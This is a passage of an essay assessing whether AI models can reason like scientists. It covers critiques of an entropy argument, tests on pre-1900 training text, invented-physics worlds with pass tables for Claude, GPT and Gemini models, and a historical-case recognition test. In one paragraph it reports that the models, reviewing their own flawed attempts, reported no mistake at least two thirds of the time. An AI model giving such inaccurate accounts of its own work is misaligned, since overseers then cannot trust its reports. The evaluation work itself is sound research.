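Balani and Panda's history is doubtful. Historians generally say Planck was looking for a theoretical basis for a formula he had fitted to new measurements, and the infinity predicted by the classical law became a famous problem only later. Their account is also not quite consistent, since they say both that observation decisively contradicted the classical law and that there were no data to compress.

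The bigger weakness is the inference from Planck's situation to a physical cost. They admit that his history doesn't measure any cost in his thinking. Their second example, Ludwig Boltzmann, counts against them. He was right that atoms exist, and he suffered professionally because his colleagues resisted the idea, not because of an error in his theory. It is also unclear why the cost would have to be physical. A program can record that a theory predicts infinity where an instrument reads a finite number, and keep running until it has dealt with the conflict.

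Balani and Panda also offer a theorem about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Because entropy depends only on the model's weights, its settings and the text so far, they conclude that it can't reflect whether the text calls for familiar knowledge or for extrapolation. This does not follow, because the text differs between the two cases and entropy can differ with it.

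The experiments Balani and Panda cite are more interesting. A Llama model with 70 billion weights correctly answered all the questions about established results but only 17% of those that required extrapolation, and its average entropy was almost the same for both. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern. Apparently, the models' uncertainty did not rise on questions beyond their abilities, which would be a handicap in scientific work. But the models are fairly old, and the results do not show that energy costs would help. Balani and Panda name two predictions that could refute their view but have tested neither.

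Both arguments are closer to a criticism of scaling than to a case against neural networks. Zahavy wants to add interactive world models, which let an agent act on a simulated environment and see what happens. One such model, DeepMind's Genie, is itself a neural network. Balani and Panda suggest hardware that keeps adjusting a network's weights while the network is running.

### Training a model on old knowledge

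Zhang describes a direct test that Demis Hassabis proposed in early 2026. An AI system would receive everything people knew before 1911 and try to produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is appealing because the system could not have read the answer.

Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model's training text up to 1911 could already include the axiom that Zahavy thinks it could never invent. The remaining work was mostly the long search for equations, which he thinks a language model could plausibly manage. To test whether a model could invent the axiom, the text would have to stop before 1907.

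Developers have already trained models on old text. *Machina Mirabilis*, with 3.3 billion weights, learned from text written before 1900, so it would have to discover special relativity before general relativity. General relativity predates the cut-off of *Talkie-1930*, but researchers could test a model with that cut-off on later discoveries such as nuclear fission. Testing a model on several discoveries would be better, because one success might be luck.

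Keeping modern knowledge out of a model trained on old texts is difficult. A book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a scanned journal. If developers use a modern model to teach the old one how to answer questions, modern ideas can slip in. The person asking the questions can also give away part of the answer, for example by asking whether space might be curved, an idea Einstein used in general relativity.

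Old text is also scarce. If developers could collect 100 billion tokens of it, a model trained on them would have an extra error of 0.20 from the lack of data, according to the corrected version of the 2022 scaling law. That is more than five times the extra error with ten trillion tokens, and a larger network would not reduce it. The figures are rough because the law's constants come from modern text, but they show why a failure would be hard to interpret. A model with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's weights and little training text might miss relativity because it is bad at reasoning in general, including reasoning that larger models can do. A success would be more informative, provided that the model itself, rather than a physicist who already knew the theory, picked out the good idea.

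### Physics that exists nowhere

Instead of removing modern physics from the training text, Zhang invented worlds in which it is false. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of them:

- In the first world, force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*) instead of mass times acceleration, so a steady push gives a steady speed and things stop as soon as the push does.
- The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and each substance moves towards its natural place.
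- In the third, called Decay World, everything that one can measure about a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, whether it is a swing, a temperature, a spin or an orbit.

A model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to propose rules that explained them without using terms such as "inertia" or "energy". It then restated its rules in a form that others could apply, predicted what would happen in new situations and reviewed its own work. Each step took place in a new session, where the model saw only its earlier answers. To pass, a model had to get the rules, the restatement and every prediction right. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised.

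| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals understate how well the models did in the first world. GPT-5.5 found the right rules, restated them properly and made correct predictions in all five attempts, but failed three only because its list of rules was disorganised. Without the requirement for an organised list, the models would have passed nine of 15 attempts. Gemini's failures were more serious. In four of its five attempts, it reintroduced ordinary physics that the observations contradicted.

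Decay World was much harder. In eight of the 15 attempts the models failed to find adequate rules, most often because they did not infer that the same rate applied to all four kinds of system. In 60 numerical predictions, they always got the direction of change right but got the amount wrong in 23. Zhang thinks they usually reverted to reasoning in terms of energy. In one observation, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which fits the swing shrinking by 1% per second (0.99^100 = 0.37). In ordinary physics, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second instead, the swing would still be 6.1 cm after 100 seconds.

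The rule may have caused part of the trouble, because two quantities can't both shrink by 1% per second if one is the square of the other. When the radius of an orbit shrinks by 1%, the area inside it shrinks by 2%. A model might therefore have had a reason to choose a different quantity as the basic one. Another reason for caution is that language models from the Claude and GPT families did most of the grading, with people settling disagreements when there were too many. Zhang also did not give the tasks to people, who might find it just as hard to forget the physics they learned at school.

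The models were worst at reviewing their own work. When an attempt contained a mistake, they reported that there was none at least two thirds of the time. The agents were also poor judges of their own research projects.

Finding *F* = *mv* from a dozen observations is more than recall, since no textbook presents it as the true law. But it is less than what Einstein did, because the observations were chosen to point to the rule and the words needed to state it already existed. The experiment shows most clearly that some current models can put aside a familiar theory when the evidence contradicts it, though none does so reliably.

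### Disguised episodes from history

A simpler test is whether a model can recognise a change of concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test of an open model with 20 billion weights on five cases, each with two competing theories. The model had to say which theory reinterpreted what scientists already knew, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three cases came from history, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the ether, and the researchers made up the other two. They presented each case with its real names, with all the names replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics removed.

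| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Statistics also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that the model seemed to be recalling these episodes rather than judging them. Relativity fits this explanation, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The explanation does not fit the made-up cases, which the model could not have remembered from a history book, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. Perhaps the names helped by showing what the theories were about. A physicist comparing two theories about "quantity K" and "object R" would also lack that information.

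The sample is very small, with 12 attempts at each case, and larger models may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could tell a reinterpretation from its rival, not that it could invent a theory. Still, a drop this large is a good reason not to treat a model's account of famous discoveries as evidence that it could have made them.

### How many scientists would pass

Jeannot calls AI's capacity for paradigm shifts unproven, and nothing in these tests contradicts him. But scientific reasoning does not seem to require a paradigm shift, since very few scientists have changed the basic concepts of their field and the rest still reason scientifically.

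*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives a rough idea of how rare this is. It used a language model to label what each of 1,547 prizewinning contributions since 1731 had changed, based on their official citations. About 45% changed how scientists describe something, and in physics about 65% did. The rest mostly added facts or instruments. Because one model did all the labelling, the paper bases no claims on these numbers. If they are even roughly right, more than a third of the prizewinning work in physics would fail this standard, and most scientists never win such a prize. The label covers modest changes, such as borrowing a method from another field, as well as revolutions like Einstein's.

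Levine sets a lower standard. She asks for general laws, causes and tested hypotheses, which scientists pursue every day using concepts they inherited. A machine could meet her standard without inventing a theory like relativity.

A fair comparison with Einstein should also account for how many physicists there were and how long he took. Thousands of physicists knew about Mercury's orbit and the conflict between Newton and Maxwell, but hardly any of them tried to develop a new theory of gravity. Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea to the final equations, had Grossmann's help with the mathematics, and published a wrong theory along the way. If a thousand copies of a model worked on such a problem for years, with tools and each other's criticism, and one of them succeeded, the model's record would be no worse than physicists' record in 1915.
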